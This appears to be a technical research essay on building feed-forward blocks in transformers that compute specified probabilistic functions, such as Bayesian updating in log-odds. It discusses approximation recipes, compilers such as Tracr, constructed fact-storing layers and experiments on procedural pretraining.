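Here π is the circle constant. The formula is inaccurate for inputs as large as ours, returning 0.299 instead of 0.56. Yang and colleagues bound its error by (|p| + |q|)³/4, which suggests shrinking the inputs. If the block divides both inputs by 10 and multiplies the result by 100, it returns 0.556. The output weights are then about 125, so an error of 0.0001 in one neuron's activation shifts the product by 0.0125. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations*, prove that four GELU neurons can approximate a product as closely as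 desired, but the weights they need grow as the permitted error shrinks.

A single bilinear layer can produce only quadratic functions of its inputs, so it cannot do the remaining step, which is to divide 0.56 by 0.62. The block can postpone the division by writing the pair (0.56, 0.06), whose ratio is the odds of a joke. To add a third clue with probability r, a later block multiplies the first number by r and the second by 1 − r. Each update takes two products, and the division can wait until some component needs the probability itself. But the numbers in the pair shrink with every update, so after many clues they may become too small for the rest of the model to read reliably.

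### Approximation with straight pieces

ReLU neurons compute functions made of straight pieces. Yang and colleagues show how to compute any continuous function of one variable with n such pieces exactly, using n + 1 neurons. At each of the n − 1 points where the slope changes, one neuron switches on and adds the difference between the new slope and the old one. The other two neurons produce the initial slope.

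Some probabilistic functions already have this form. If we don't know whether two events are independent, the probability that both occur can be anything from max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q), which for our inputs means from 0.5 to 0.7. A few ReLU neurons can compute both limits exactly, but they can only approximate pq, the probability if the events are independent, which is 0.56 here.

The sigmoid is curved, so a block that converts log-odds into a probability has to approximate it too. Divide the range from −8 to 8 into 32 pieces of width h = 0.5 and join the correct values at their ends with straight lines. The error is at most

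h²/8 × (largest second derivative of the sigmoid) = 0.25/8 × 0.0962 ≈ 0.003

For log-odds of 2.2336, the approximation gives 0.901 instead of 0.903. The recipe uses 33 neurons, about 1% of those in one layer of GPT-2 small. Halving the width of the pieces divides the error by four, so 65 neurons would bring it below 0.001.

Products need about the same number of neurons. Approximating each of the two squares with 16 straight pieces takes 34 neurons in total and keeps the error of pq below 0.001 for all probabilities p and q. The same constructions work with smoother activations if the developer uses larger weights. Huben and Morris (2023) note in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that SiLU(kz)/k differs from ReLU(z) by at most 0.2785/k. With k = 100, replacing every ReLU in the sigmoid block would add an error of at most 0.0014.

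An attention head can compute a sigmoid exactly. If it can attend to only two positions, with scores L and 0, softmax gives the first a weight of σ(L), so one head is enough to convert log-odds into a probability. Huben and Morris use this fact to build feed-forward neurons out of attention heads, but converting one layer of GPT-3 would add 49,152 heads to the layer's existing 96.

The full Bayesian update is much harder to approximate from plain probabilities, because it changes abruptly where strong pieces of evidence conflict. Inputs of 0.999 and 0.001 cancel and give 0.5, but lowering the first input to 0.99 gives 0.09. With inputs of exactly 1 and 0, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. In log-odds, lowering the first input from 0.999 to 0.99 only moves one term of the sum from 6.9 to 4.6, and the layer adds it as accurately as any other number.

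Converting probabilities to log-odds before adding them confines this difficulty to a function of one variable. Log-odds go to negative or positive infinity as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so the developer must choose a range of probabilities, such as 0.01 to 0.99. Keeping the error within 0.01 on that range takes about 350 straight pieces of equal width, but fewer than 30 if the pieces narrow toward the ends. Yakovlev and Puchkin similarly handle division with intervals that narrow toward zero, where 1/x changes fastest. After the log-odds are added, a second feed-forward layer could apply the sigmoid to the sum.

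### What universal approximation leaves out

By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to within any chosen error above zero everywhere in the region, provided it has enough neurons and a suitable activation function, such as ReLU or GELU. Yang and colleagues trace the result to work by Cybenko and by Hornik and colleagues, both from 1989. The theorem does not apply to bilinear layers, which compute only quadratic functions however wide they are. It also does not apply to the Bayesian update on plain probabilities unless the developer excludes the corners where the update is undefined.

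The theorem also doesn't limit the number of neurons to what a real layer contains. Yang and colleagues describe a way to compute any function of m yes-or-no inputs with ReLUs, using one neuron for each of the 2^m input combinations. Eleven inputs take 2,048 neurons, and twelve take 4,096, which is more than a layer of GPT-2 small has. Yang and colleagues note that their method may not be the most efficient, but some functions can't be described more briefly than by a full table. Noisy-OR avoids the problem because it describes m possible causes with m numbers. Adding log-odds also avoids it, because each new clue contributes one term. Functions with this kind of structure are much better candidates for a small block than arbitrary probability tables.

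Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Computing a product accurately with GELU neurons requires small input weights and very large output weights that almost cancel one another, and gradient descent from ordinary random weights may settle on something less accurate. The straight-piece approximations above are only estimates of what is possible, because they assume equally spaced pieces, and a trained block of 33 neurons could place its pieces better or worse than that.

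The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. In the sigmoid block, the last straight piece keeps rising slightly, so log-odds of 20 produce a "probability" of 1.005. Making the function flat below −8 and above 8 fixes this without extra neurons, but every value above 8 then becomes 0.9997, so the block gives the same output for odds of 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1. According to Yakovlev and Puchkin, earlier work on approximating smooth functions gave no error bounds beyond the original region. Their bound for the GELU product holds over any range, but it grows with the cube of the range, so doubling the range makes the bound eight times as large. Log-odds have no natural limit, so plain probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, have an advantage here.

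### Getting the evidence to the block intact

If one clue about the joke is in the speaker's wording and the other is in a listener's reply, the block needs attention to bring them together. But attention averages the evidence, which should be added. A head that attends equally to the two clues outputs half their sum of 2.2336, or 1.117. The sigmoid of 1.117 is 0.753, a lower probability than the first clue alone would justify.

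Two heads could solve this by fetching one clue each. A single head could also solve it by dividing its attention equally among the two clues and a fixed token that carries the number 1 in a separate direction. Its output would then contain a third of the summed log-odds and the number 1/3, and dividing the first by the second gives the correct sum. The bracket-matching model that Huang and colleagues decompiled had learned to use its start marker in a similar way.

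The layer normalisation before the block causes the same kind of error. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation (learned constants then rescale each entry). If the rest of the stream doubles in size while the log-odds stay at 2.2336, the block therefore receives roughly half the number it did before, and again returns 0.753 instead of 0.903. This is likely to matter in practice. Huben and Morris cite measurements in which GPT-2's residual stream grows in size across layers, so a block built for one layer may return the wrong probability for the same log-odds in another.

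A reference coordinate, a direction that always holds the number 1, solves this problem. Normalisation multiplies the log-odds L and the reference by the same factor c, so the block receives cL and c, whose ratio is still L. Yang and colleagues describe such an encoding, which stores a number x as (x, 1, −x, −1). The negative copies make the mean zero, so subtracting it has no effect. For x = 2.2336, normalising these four entries gives about (1.291, 0.578, −1.291, −0.578), and 1.291/0.578 ≈ 2.2336. In a real stream the other entries also affect c, but c still multiplies both coordinates.

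A ReLU block can use the reference without dividing by it. Wherever the sigmoid recipe subtracts a constant t, the block subtracts ct, where c is the reference. Since ReLU(cL − ct) = c × ReLU(L − t), this multiplies the whole output by c, and the block can write c beside it as a new reference for whatever reads the result. GELU and SiLU do not scale this way, so blocks that use their curvature need inputs of a predictable size.

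Another option is to keep c almost constant. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024) does this by adding very large constants to the vector, which then determine nearly all of its length. If two entries hold 1,000 and −1,000, doubling the length of the rest of the vector from 50 to 100 changes c by only about 0.2%. But every other component that reads the vector would also receive much smaller inputs, so this method is easier to use in a transformer built by hand than in a language model, where thousands of learned functions share the same stream.

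A feed-forward block can compute a probability but cannot sample from it, because the same input vector always produces the same output. If the probability of "joke" is 0.903, the block can return that number, but it can't output "joke" in 90.3% of runs. In a language model, a program outside the network makes the random choice when it draws a token from the final distribution. A developer could make a block sample by giving it a random number between 0 and 1 and having it test whether that number is below 0.903. Two ReLU neurons can approximate this test, with a narrow ramp instead of a jump from no to yes. An ordinary transformer has no such random input, so the layers after the block have to work with the probability itself.

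## How would a block be given its function before the main training?

A developer who wants a block that combines two clues about a joke can train its weights on examples or calculate them directly. To train it, the developer has to make several choices that Bayes' rule does not determine.

### From a formula to a trained block

The developer starts by writing the function down. With even starting odds and independent clues, it is

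f(a, b) = σ(a + b)

where a and b are the log-odds of a joke given each clue alone. The specification also needs a range. If each clue can leave the probability anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999, then a and b run from −6.9 to 6.9, and their sum runs from −13.8 to 13.8.

The formula takes log-odds as inputs and gives a plain probability as output, which settles part of the encoding. If the output were also in log-odds, the block would only have to add, and it wouldn't be worth training. The developer still has to choose directions u₁ and u₂ for the inputs and v for the output. If layer normalisation comes before the block, the residual stream also needs a reference coordinate.

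Training reduces the average error over the synthetic inputs, so the block becomes most accurate where those inputs are most common. If a program draws the two probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, one example in 10,000 has both below 0.01. If it draws their log-odds evenly from −6.9 to 6.9 instead, about one example in 36 has both below 0.01.

The program also has to add to each input a random vector at right angles to u₁ and u₂. Gradient descent changes the input weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If every input were just a u₁ + b u₂, the weights for all the other directions would keep their random starting values, and inside a language model the block would respond to whatever other layers had written along those directions. Training with the random vector pushes these weights toward zero. The program can also imitate layer normalisation by multiplying each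 input vector by a varying factor.

The developer then needs a loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Squared error is the usual choice for fitting a curve, but it barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. Suppose two clues each imply a probability of about 0.003 that the speaker is joking, and together they imply about 0.00001. If the block returns 0.001 instead, the squared error is only about one millionth, but the log-odds are off by 4.6. A third clue that is 1,000 times as likely if the speaker is joking should then raise the probability to about 0.01, but starting from 0.001, it raises it to about 0.5.

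An alternative is the KL divergence between the correct probability t and the block's answer y:

t log(t/y) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − y))

This is the average extra penalty that a forecaster would pay, under the usual logarithmic scoring of predictions, for using y instead of t. A developer could also square the difference in log-odds. The three losses disagree widely about which of two mistakes is worse:

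| Loss | 0.001 where the truth is 0.00001 | 0.53 where the truth is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in probability | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| KL divergence | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| Squared error in log-odds | 21.2 | 0.014 |

The right loss depends on how later layers use the number. If they use it to weigh two possible continuations of a sentence, an error of 0.001 hardly matters, and squared error is good enough. If they update it with more evidence, the error in log-odds carries over in full. The KL divergence and the log-odds loss need outputs strictly between 0 and 1, so the developer has to clip the output of a ReLU block, which can fall slightly outside that range.

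Fitting a few dozen neurons to such examples takes little computing, and the program can supply fresh ones for testing. To insert the trained block, the developer copies its input weights into some rows of W₁ and its output weights into the matching columns of W₂, then gives the rest of the model random weights. The block must come after the attention layers that collect the clues and before the layers that use the result. Nobody knows in advance which layers those will be, so a middle layer is a reasonable guess. The developer then trains the whole model on text, with the block either frozen or free to change.

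### A precedent in private data selection

*SELECTFORMER* (Ouyang, Lin and Ji, 2023) carried out most of this sequence for a different purpose, which was to help a model's owner choose which training data to buy before seeing any of it. The buyer runs a small model on the seller's data and picks the examples the model is least certain about. To keep both the data and the model secret, the two sides use multi-party computation, in which each holds only a meaningless share of every number. Addition and multiplication are fairly efficient this way, but functions such as softmax are not. In one transformer layer, softmax accounted for 81.9% of the data the two sides exchanged.

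Ouyang and colleagues therefore replaced three operations with small networks, each with a ReLU layer between two linear layers. The first approximated the softmax in attention, the second the reciprocal in layer normalisation, and the third both the final softmax and the entropy calculation, which measures how uncertain the resulting probabilities are. These networks have the same form as feed-forward blocks, and the third computes a specified probabilistic function. However, they are not feed-forward blocks in the sense used here, because the method removes the transformer's own feed-forward layers.

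To train the small networks, Ouyang and colleagues took the lower layers of the buyer's model, fine-tuned them on a small sample of the data (3,521 examples on average) and recorded the inputs to each operation. The sample was too small to train the networks, but the recorded inputs roughly followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). So they estimated its mean and spread, drew 5.12 million synthetic inputs for each kind of operation and calculated the correct outputs. They trained the small networks separately on these pairs, which took minutes, then inserted them and fine-tuned the whole model on the original sample.

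Choosing data for one task took about 20 hours, instead of 3,740 hours with the buyer's full model. Across two target models and three text-classification tasks, the replacements changed accuracy by between −1.24 and +1.21 percentage points compared with the exact operations, which is about as large as the spread reported for each figure. The attention softmax was the hardest to replace. Keeping the exact version improved five of the six results, by up to 1.84 points.

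These accuracies are weaker evidence for the proposal than they look. They were measured on the buyer's model after it had trained on the selected data, and selection depends only on how the examples rank by uncertainty. A replacement could therefore get every probability somewhat wrong and still pick nearly the same examples. The final fine-tuning could also have changed what the small networks computed, which can't be detected from accuracy or running time.

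Ouyang and colleagues also had a great advantage over the developer of the joke block because their model already existed. They could measure the inputs each replacement would receive, and the surrounding layers already produced and used those numbers in a fixed format. A developer who builds the block first has to guess the distribution of its inputs. If the real log-odds mostly fall between −1 and 1, a block trained evenly out to 6.9 uses most of its neurons for cases that rarely arise. If they often reach 20, the block fails on inputs outside its training range.

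### Calculating the weights

A compiler can produce a block's weights without any training. Tracr, a compiler for RASP programs, turns each operation that acts on one position at a time into feed-forward weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes two ways to encode variables. A categorical variable has one direction for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable has a single direction, and the value along it is the number.

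One of Tracr's example programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its first line, is_x = (tokens == "x"), compiles to a feed-forward layer that reads the direction for the token "x" and writes a 1 in a direction called is_x. Attention then averages is_x over the current and earlier positions. For the tokens x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

For a function of two categorical variables, Tracr makes a lookup table over all pairs of values. If we round each clue's probability to one of nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, the joke block needs 81 neurons, one for each pair. The neuron for 0.8 and 0.7 could compute ReLU(s + t − 1), where s is 1 if the first clue is at 0.8 and t is 1 if the second is at 0.7. The neuron is active only when both are 1, and its output weights then supply the answer, 0.903. With 99 levels, the table would need 9,801 neurons, more than three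 times the width of a layer in GPT-2 small. Numerical inputs avoid this growth. Tracr divides a number's range into intervals and assigns an output to each, so a single table for σ could take the sum a + b as its input.

Tracr can choose good intervals because it traces the whole program and works out every value a variable might take. It also gives each variable its own directions throughout the network and leaves out layer normalisation. A developer who compiles only one block loses these guarantees, because the rest of the model is not a program that Tracr can trace.

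*Tracr* describes two limitations that matter here. The first is that RASP maps a sequence to a definite output sequence, so it cannot describe the parts of a language model that make some next tokens more likely and others less. The compiler can still handle numbers that happen to be probabilities, such as the fraction above. The second is that hand-coded layers are unrealistic and inefficient. *Tracr* suggests learning the layers in isolation instead, then assembling them by hand into a full model. The procedure for the joke block is the same, except that the main training would follow.

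A compression experiment in the same work suggests that training can change a compiled model's encoding even when only one matrix is trained. The researchers compressed the model's residual stream into fewer dimensions by training a matrix that translated between the large stream and the small one, and they froze everything else. The training objective rewarded the compressed model for matching the original's output at every layer as well as at the end. A compressed sorting program reached almost perfect accuracy, but its outputs at individual layers still differed substantially from the original's. The original stored each number's target position as a category, whereas the compressed model appeared to store it as a single number.

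*ALTA* divides the work in much the same way. A program consists of variables, attention heads and an "MLP function", which specifies how the feed-forward layers update the variables at each position. An interpreter runs the program directly, so a developer can check it before a compiler turns it into weights. ALTA supports many deterministic algorithms but has limited support for arithmetic and none for probabilistic outputs, so it is better suited to a rule over a few categories than to σ(a + b).

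### How good are constructed weights?

The most careful comparisons of constructed and trained feed-forward layers concern facts rather than rules. Here, a fact is an arbitrary pairing of an input vector (the key) with an output vector (the value), such as a country with its capital. The layer stores the fact if its output for that key scores higher against the correct value than against any other.

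Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, explain their method with a simple case. Suppose each key has a 1 in position i, a −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and the layer should return an arbitrary number h(i, j). They use a gated layer with one neuron per position, in which each neuron multiplies its gate by a weighted sum of the key. The gate ReLU(x_k) is 1 for neuron i and 0 for every other neuron. In neuron i's weighted sum, the −1 in position j is multiplied by the weight −h(i, j), which gives h(i, j). Ten neurons can therefore store 90 arbitrary numbers exactly.

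For more general keys, they choose the gate weights at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other input weights. They also compress the values into short vectors, which the output matrix expands again. These constructed layers need about 20 times as many weights as trained ones to store the same facts, or about four times as many if gradient descent fits the compressing and expanding parts separately. A later method, from *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), solves a least-squares problem for each weight matrix in turn and needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as training does.

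A public challenge to hand-code a small memorising network has produced a similar gap. The network receives two tokens and must return the label randomly assigned to that pair. In the organisers' solution, each label has a set of neurons that stay inactive for every pair with that label, and the output weights lower a label's score whenever one of its neurons is active. At a 90% accuracy threshold, this network stores roughly a tenth as many pairs as a trained one of the same size. Setting only the input weights by hand and training the output weights narrows the gap to a factor of about 3.5. The trained networks seem to rely on patterns of active neurons instead, so a hand-coded network could match their capacity without working the way they do.

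Random facts are the hardest case for this kind of construction because they have no pattern to exploit. Bayes' rule is much easier. The 33-neuron recipe for the sigmoid already has an error of at most 0.003 on its range, so a block with calculated weights can be small. A developer could start from that recipe and use gradient descent to move the points where the slope changes, without needing a random start or a clever construction.

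### Attaching a library of operations

Other researchers attach exact operations to a language model without putting them in its feed-forward layers. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) defines neural compilation as turning code into network parameters that express exactly the same program. An earlier system, CoNN, used Tracr to compile addition and subtraction into a calculator that wrote its answer directly as tokens. That works for standalone sums but not for a calculation whose result the model needs for its next step.

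*Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* proposes adding memory, registers (slots that hold intermediate values), basic operations and a variable number of processing steps to a billion-parameter architecture based on Meta's open model LLaMA 3.2. The model starts with a library of compiled algorithms. The training signal can pass through these algorithms, so the rest of the model can learn when to call them. The reported experiments test only feasibility, by fine-tuning a small transformer on simple algorithmic tasks.

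A separate module of this kind makes it easier to see when the model uses an operation, because the call goes through a known place. But the model still has to learn to pass the right values to the module. A compiled version of Bayes' rule would return a wrong answer if the model loaded the wrong probability into a register.

### Inserting a block without disturbing the model

If the developer added the joke block partway through the main training, its output would suddenly change the residual stream, and layers that had adapted to the old stream might make worse predictions. The standard precaution is to give new neurons zero output weights. A neuron whose output vector vᵢ is zero adds nothing to the stream, so the model's predictions stay exactly the same. Training can then increase vᵢ where that helps.

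For a block that already has a function, however, this erases half of it. In the sigmoid recipe, the output weights hold all the changes of slope. The developer can keep them by multiplying the whole output F(x) by one adjustable number g:

x_new = x + g F(x)

Setting g = 0 leaves the model unchanged and the block's weights intact. The gradient for g depends on whether F(x) points in a direction that would reduce the loss, so training can raise g if the block's output is useful.

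The training signal reaches earlier layers through the block only in proportion to g, so while g is zero, attention learns nothing about which evidence the block needs. The block then computes probabilities from arbitrary inputs, so its output is unlikely to be useful and g is unlikely to grow in a consistent direction. Starting g at a small value such as 0.01 lets some signal through and causes only a small disturbance.

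If the rest of the model starts from random weights, there are no good predictions to protect, but a small g still helps. The block's early output is noise because its inputs are not yet meaningful, and with a larger g, later layers may learn to ignore or cancel that output before the inputs improve.

### What will the block's inputs mean?

Before the main training, the residual stream does not contain log-odds. The developer can choose u₁ and u₂, but no component yet writes the strength of a clue in those directions or reads a probability from v. This problem does not arise when Tracr compiles a whole model, because it constructs every component. Methods that add an algorithm to an already trained language model, such as Tracr-injection, can adapt to the model's existing encodings. A developer who makes the block first has to create the encoding or wait for it to appear during the main training.

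One option is to reserve u₁, u₂ and v in advance by setting other components' weights in those directions to zero, except in the components meant to deliver the clues or use the result. One block would take only three of the 768 directions, though a library of 100 such blocks would take 300. Reserving a direction only determines where a number goes. To make attention write the log-odds of a joke at u₁, the developer needs examples with the correct log-odds, which ordinary text does not provide. The developer could use a program to generate short passages in which each clue has a known reliability, then penalise the gap between the number at u₁ and the correct one during training. It is an open question whether a model trained this way would also represent clues in ordinary text as log-odds.

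Adapters let the rest of the model determine the encoding, and they can adjust if it changes during training. An adapter is a small trainable map. Here, one adapter reads two numbers, α·x and β·x, from the stream and passes them to the frozen block, and a similar one translates the block's output. Together they have only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. Because they are linear, the developer can later merge them into the block's own matrices without changing the architecture.

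The same freedom makes adapters a poor guarantee of meaning. With an adapter in front, the joke block computes

σ(α·x + β·x) = σ((α + β)·x)

which is what a single sigmoid neuron reading one direction would compute. Nothing in the calculation requires α·x and β·x to be the log-odds of separate clues. They could be two halves of any quantity for which a smooth switch between 0 and 1 is useful. Log-odds make Bayes' rule so simple that almost all of its meaning lies in the inputs. A block that reads plain probabilities would have a more distinctive function, because it has to multiply and divide, but it would be harder to build and would misbehave if the adapter sent it numbers outside the range from 0 to 1.

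The developer can also freeze the block with no adapter and rely on earlier layers learning to write to it during the main training. The error signal passes back through the block, so attention and earlier feed-forward layers can learn which inputs lead to better predictions. For our block, the signal is multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 when the combined log-odds are 0 but only 0.00005 when they are 10. If the block's inputs are large early in training, almost no error signal reaches the preceding layers through it. The model may also never learn to use the block if it finds another way to combine the clues, as the models that solved their tasks without a feed-forward operation did.

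The best evidence that a transformer can learn to use a ready-made block comes from the fact-storing layers. Garcia and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer a sequence containing one key among irrelevant tokens, and it had to return the value stored for that key. They made the feed-forward layer first, froze it, and trained the rest of the transformer around it. The transformer learned to find the key and pass it to the layer. It needed at most three times as many feed-forward weights with their best constructed layers as with trained ones. The gap was larger when they tested the layers alone.

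Attention never delivered the key perfectly, and the possible error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. Garcia and colleagues therefore looked at the margin by which a layer's output scores the correct value above its nearest competitor. When a layer is tested alone, any margin above zero gives the correct answer. But when they inserted frozen layers of different widths behind frozen attention, accuracy stayed low until the margin was clearly above zero. Dugan and colleagues found a related trade-off between how many facts a layer stores and how easily a transformer can use it. Usability depended on the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. They also had to modify the transformer's architecture slightly before it could use constructed layers.

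For the joke block, this is a strong reason to prefer log-odds as inputs. If the value of a that attention delivers is off by 0.1, the output of σ(a + b) changes by at most 0.025. A block that reads plain probabilities can magnify an error about 250 times when one clue gives a probability of 0.999 and the other gives 0.001. So a developer should add noise to u₁ and u₂ during the block's own training and check that the answers change only as much as the formula implies.

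Garcia and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the model had learned to use the layer as a separate part. They trained a one-layer transformer containing a frozen fact-storing layer on sentences about books and authors, then swapped in a layer that stored a revised set of facts, without further training. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a test that combines giving the new answers, keeping the unchanged ones and handling rephrased questions. The best existing method for editing facts in the weights scored 0.550. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 2% on tokens unrelated to the facts. A developer could similarly replace the joke block with one that assumes different starting odds and see whether the model's judgements shift by the right amount.

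This is encouraging evidence for freezing the block and training the rest, but the task made the model unusually likely to use the frozen layer. Garcia and colleagues built each layer for a known set of key and value vectors, so part of the encoding was fixed from the start. The answers were also arbitrary facts that the model could get from the frozen layer, whereas a language model could learn its own way to weigh two clues about a joke instead of using the block. Their transformers had a single layer, so no earlier feed-forward layer could do the frozen layer's job first.

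The most promising approach for a first experiment is probably to combine a fixed encoding with some training of the layers around the block. The developer would freeze the joke block and train the surrounding attention on generated passages with known clues, so that something writes log-odds at u₁ and u₂ before the main training on text begins. This training would also change the other weights, including those in feed-forward layers with no specified function.

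## What does pretraining on rule-generated data leave in the feed-forward layers?

One way to learn what training on generated data does for feed-forward weights is to keep those weights, discard the rest of the model and train a new model around them. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with very small transformers in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, extended the experiments to language models in *Procedural Pretraining*.

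### The rules, the models and the transfers

Both papers use procedural data, meaning data that an explicit rule generates, as opposed to text written by people or by another trained model. Most of the rules turn a random string of symbols into another string, which the model has to predict:

| Rule | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Set (remove repeats) | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
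| Union (merge two strings, remove repeats) | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Stack (add symbols, remove the latest at each "pop") | 1 2 3 pop | 2 1 |

Another kind of data consists of balanced brackets of several types, such as ( [ { } ] ), and the model predicts each next symbol. In a variant, the brackets don't have to nest properly.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries defines the rule. The model receives an entire row of 100 cells at each position and predicts the next row. Since the current row contains everything the prediction needs, the model doesn't need attention to retrieve information from earlier rows, and the feed-forward layers probably do most of the computation. Of all these rules, Rule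 110 is the closest to a specified function for a feed-forward block. However, the small model must compress the 100 cells into a vector of 16 numbers, so it can only approximate the rule.

The small models have two layers and, at GPT-2's usual ratio, 64 neurons in each feed-forward layer. The main language models are the size of GPT-2 small. For both, the researchers trained a whole model on one kind of procedural data and then moved some of its weights into a new model. Full transfer moves all the layers. Attention-only transfer moves the attention weights and leaves the feed-forward (MLP) weights random, and MLP-only transfer does the reverse. The researchers then trained the new model on its real task without freezing any weights.

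### A head start on English

The clearest result in favour of feed-forward weights comes from C4, a large collection of web text. Jiang and colleagues trained a model from random weights on 655 million tokens and measured how much text a model with procedural pretraining needed to reach the same loss. It needed 55% as much with full transfer and 42%, or about 275 million tokens, with MLP-only transfer. Token embeddings were reset to random values in both cases, so the comparison suggests that the pretrained attention weights were a worse start for English than random ones.

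MLP-only transfer also did best on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On Java code without documentation, however, attention-only transfer worked best, and full transfer was best on documented code and on mathematics problems written partly in words. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the result for English, but they find it intriguing because researchers usually regard feed-forward layers as stores of facts, and procedural data contain no facts about the world.

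The improvement looks larger when measured by text saved than by perplexity. Late in training, a model gains little from each additional token, so a slightly better model can match the baseline with far less text. At 1.3 billion weights, a model pretrained on Union matched the baseline with 66% of the C4 text, but when both models trained on all of it, pretraining lowered perplexity only from 28.8 to 27.3. That run used full transfer, so we don't know whether the extra advantage of MLP-only transfer holds at that size.

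These models also trained on little text for their size, about five tokens per weight. Good initial weights matter most when training is short, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leading language models train on much more data relative to their size. They tuned the length of the procedural sequences and the number of pretraining steps, which somewhat favours the pretrained models. Still, MLP-only transfer remained the best option for C4 when they changed the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

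This shows that feed-forward weights can be useful to a language model that shares nothing else with the model they were trained in, which is encouraging for the proposal to prepare feed-forward layers in advance. But the weights could still change during the new model's training, and nobody checked what they computed before or after it.

### Little benefit on algorithmic tasks

If the feed-forward layers had learned general operations, we might expect the same transfer to help with algorithmic tasks. The researchers tested this on four main tasks. In the haystack task, the model receives 30 marker-value pairs and has to return the value for one marker. Addition uses two five-digit numbers. Reversed addition uses ten-digit numbers with the last digit first, so the model can carry digits in the order it writes them. Sorting puts ten numbers in order.

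The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Starting weights | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |
| Rule 110, full transfer | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 69.6 ± 7.9 | 91.0 ± 16.1 | 76.9 ± 1.4 |
| Rule 110, MLP-only | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 14.4 | 70.5 ± 31.6 | 77.1 ± 8.1 |
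| Set, attention-only | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 81.1 ± 12.2 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 98.1 ± 2.8 |
| Set attention with Rule 110 feed-forward layers | 94.4 ± 2.5 | 80.3 ± 13.9 | 82.9 ± 16.9 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |

Transferring only the MLP weights after pretraining on Rule 110 gives lower average scores than random weights on three tasks and a higher average score on addition. Only the drop on the haystack task is clearly larger than chance would explain. On reversed addition, the averages differ by 5.9 points, but the ten runs vary so much that the uncertainty in that difference is about 12 points.

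When only the feed-forward weights were transferred, all nine kinds of procedural data gave lower average scores than random weights on the haystack task, reversed addition and sorting. On addition, seven of the nine gave a higher average, but the largest gain was 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 12.2 across runs. Shinnick and colleagues point out that transferring feed-forward weights gave better results on reversed addition than transferring attention weights. This is true for most of the nine, but mainly because their attention weights lowered the score even more.

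Sometimes the benefit seems to depend on transferring both the attention and feed-forward (MLP) weights. After pretraining on four types of nested brackets, full transfer raises haystack accuracy from 11.3% to 98.3%, but attention-only transfer gives 11.6% and MLP-only transfer 8.7%. In other cases, transferring the feed-forward weights may reduce accuracy. After pretraining on Identity, attention-only transfer gives 99.0% on the haystack task and full transfer only 18.8%. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that these feed-forward weights contain mechanisms specific to the pretraining task. The comparison can't quite establish this, because their attention-only models also start with random embeddings, so the pretrained embeddings may be partly responsible for the lower accuracy.

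The last row of the table is the most promising for a library of parts. The attention layers come from a model trained on Set and the feed-forward layers from one trained on Rule 110, so the two had never worked together. The combined model does well on all four tasks. Compared with Set attention and random feed-forward weights, it gains 28.5 points on reversed addition, far more than the spread across runs would explain, and changes little elsewhere. (The haystack average rises by 5.5 points, but its spread before the change was 27.1.)

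However, a model that starts from entirely random weights already reaches 76.4% on reversed addition. Set attention lowers this to 54.4%, and adding the Rule 110 layers raises it to 82.9%, which is within noise of the random start. The Rule 110 layers may therefore have offset the harm from the Set attention without adding a skill of their own. Repeating the experiment with feed-forward layers pretrained on several other rules would show whether Rule 110 matters here or whether almost any pretrained feed-forward layers would work as well.

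### Does pretraining only change the scale of the weights?

Transformers are sensitive to the size of their starting weights, so pretraining on any data might help later training simply by moving the weights to a better scale, without teaching the network any function. This objection is serious because scale alone produced much of the benefit in an earlier experiment.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, tested T5-Small, a 60-million-weight transformer, on six tasks that included summarising news, answering questions about a passage and translating Java into C#. They measured how much of the performance gap between a model with random weights and one pretrained on ordinary text other starting points closed. Pretraining on the synthetic task Set closed 65% on average. They then drew new random weights with the same mean and standard deviation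 as each Set-trained weight matrix. This closed 39% of the gap, about three fifths as much as Set, even though the new weights kept no information about the rule beyond those statistics.

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues copied the scale of one kind of component at a time and left everything else at its default. Copying the scale of the feed-forward weights from the Set model gave no benefit. The summarisation score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 18.7, compared with 18.9 for random weights, and accuracy at turning spoken-style requests into formal commands was 36.5%, compared with 38.6%. Copying the scale of the normalisation constants just before attention raised the two results to 25.1 and 58.9%. The objection is therefore strong for the model as a whole but much weaker for the feed-forward weights alone.

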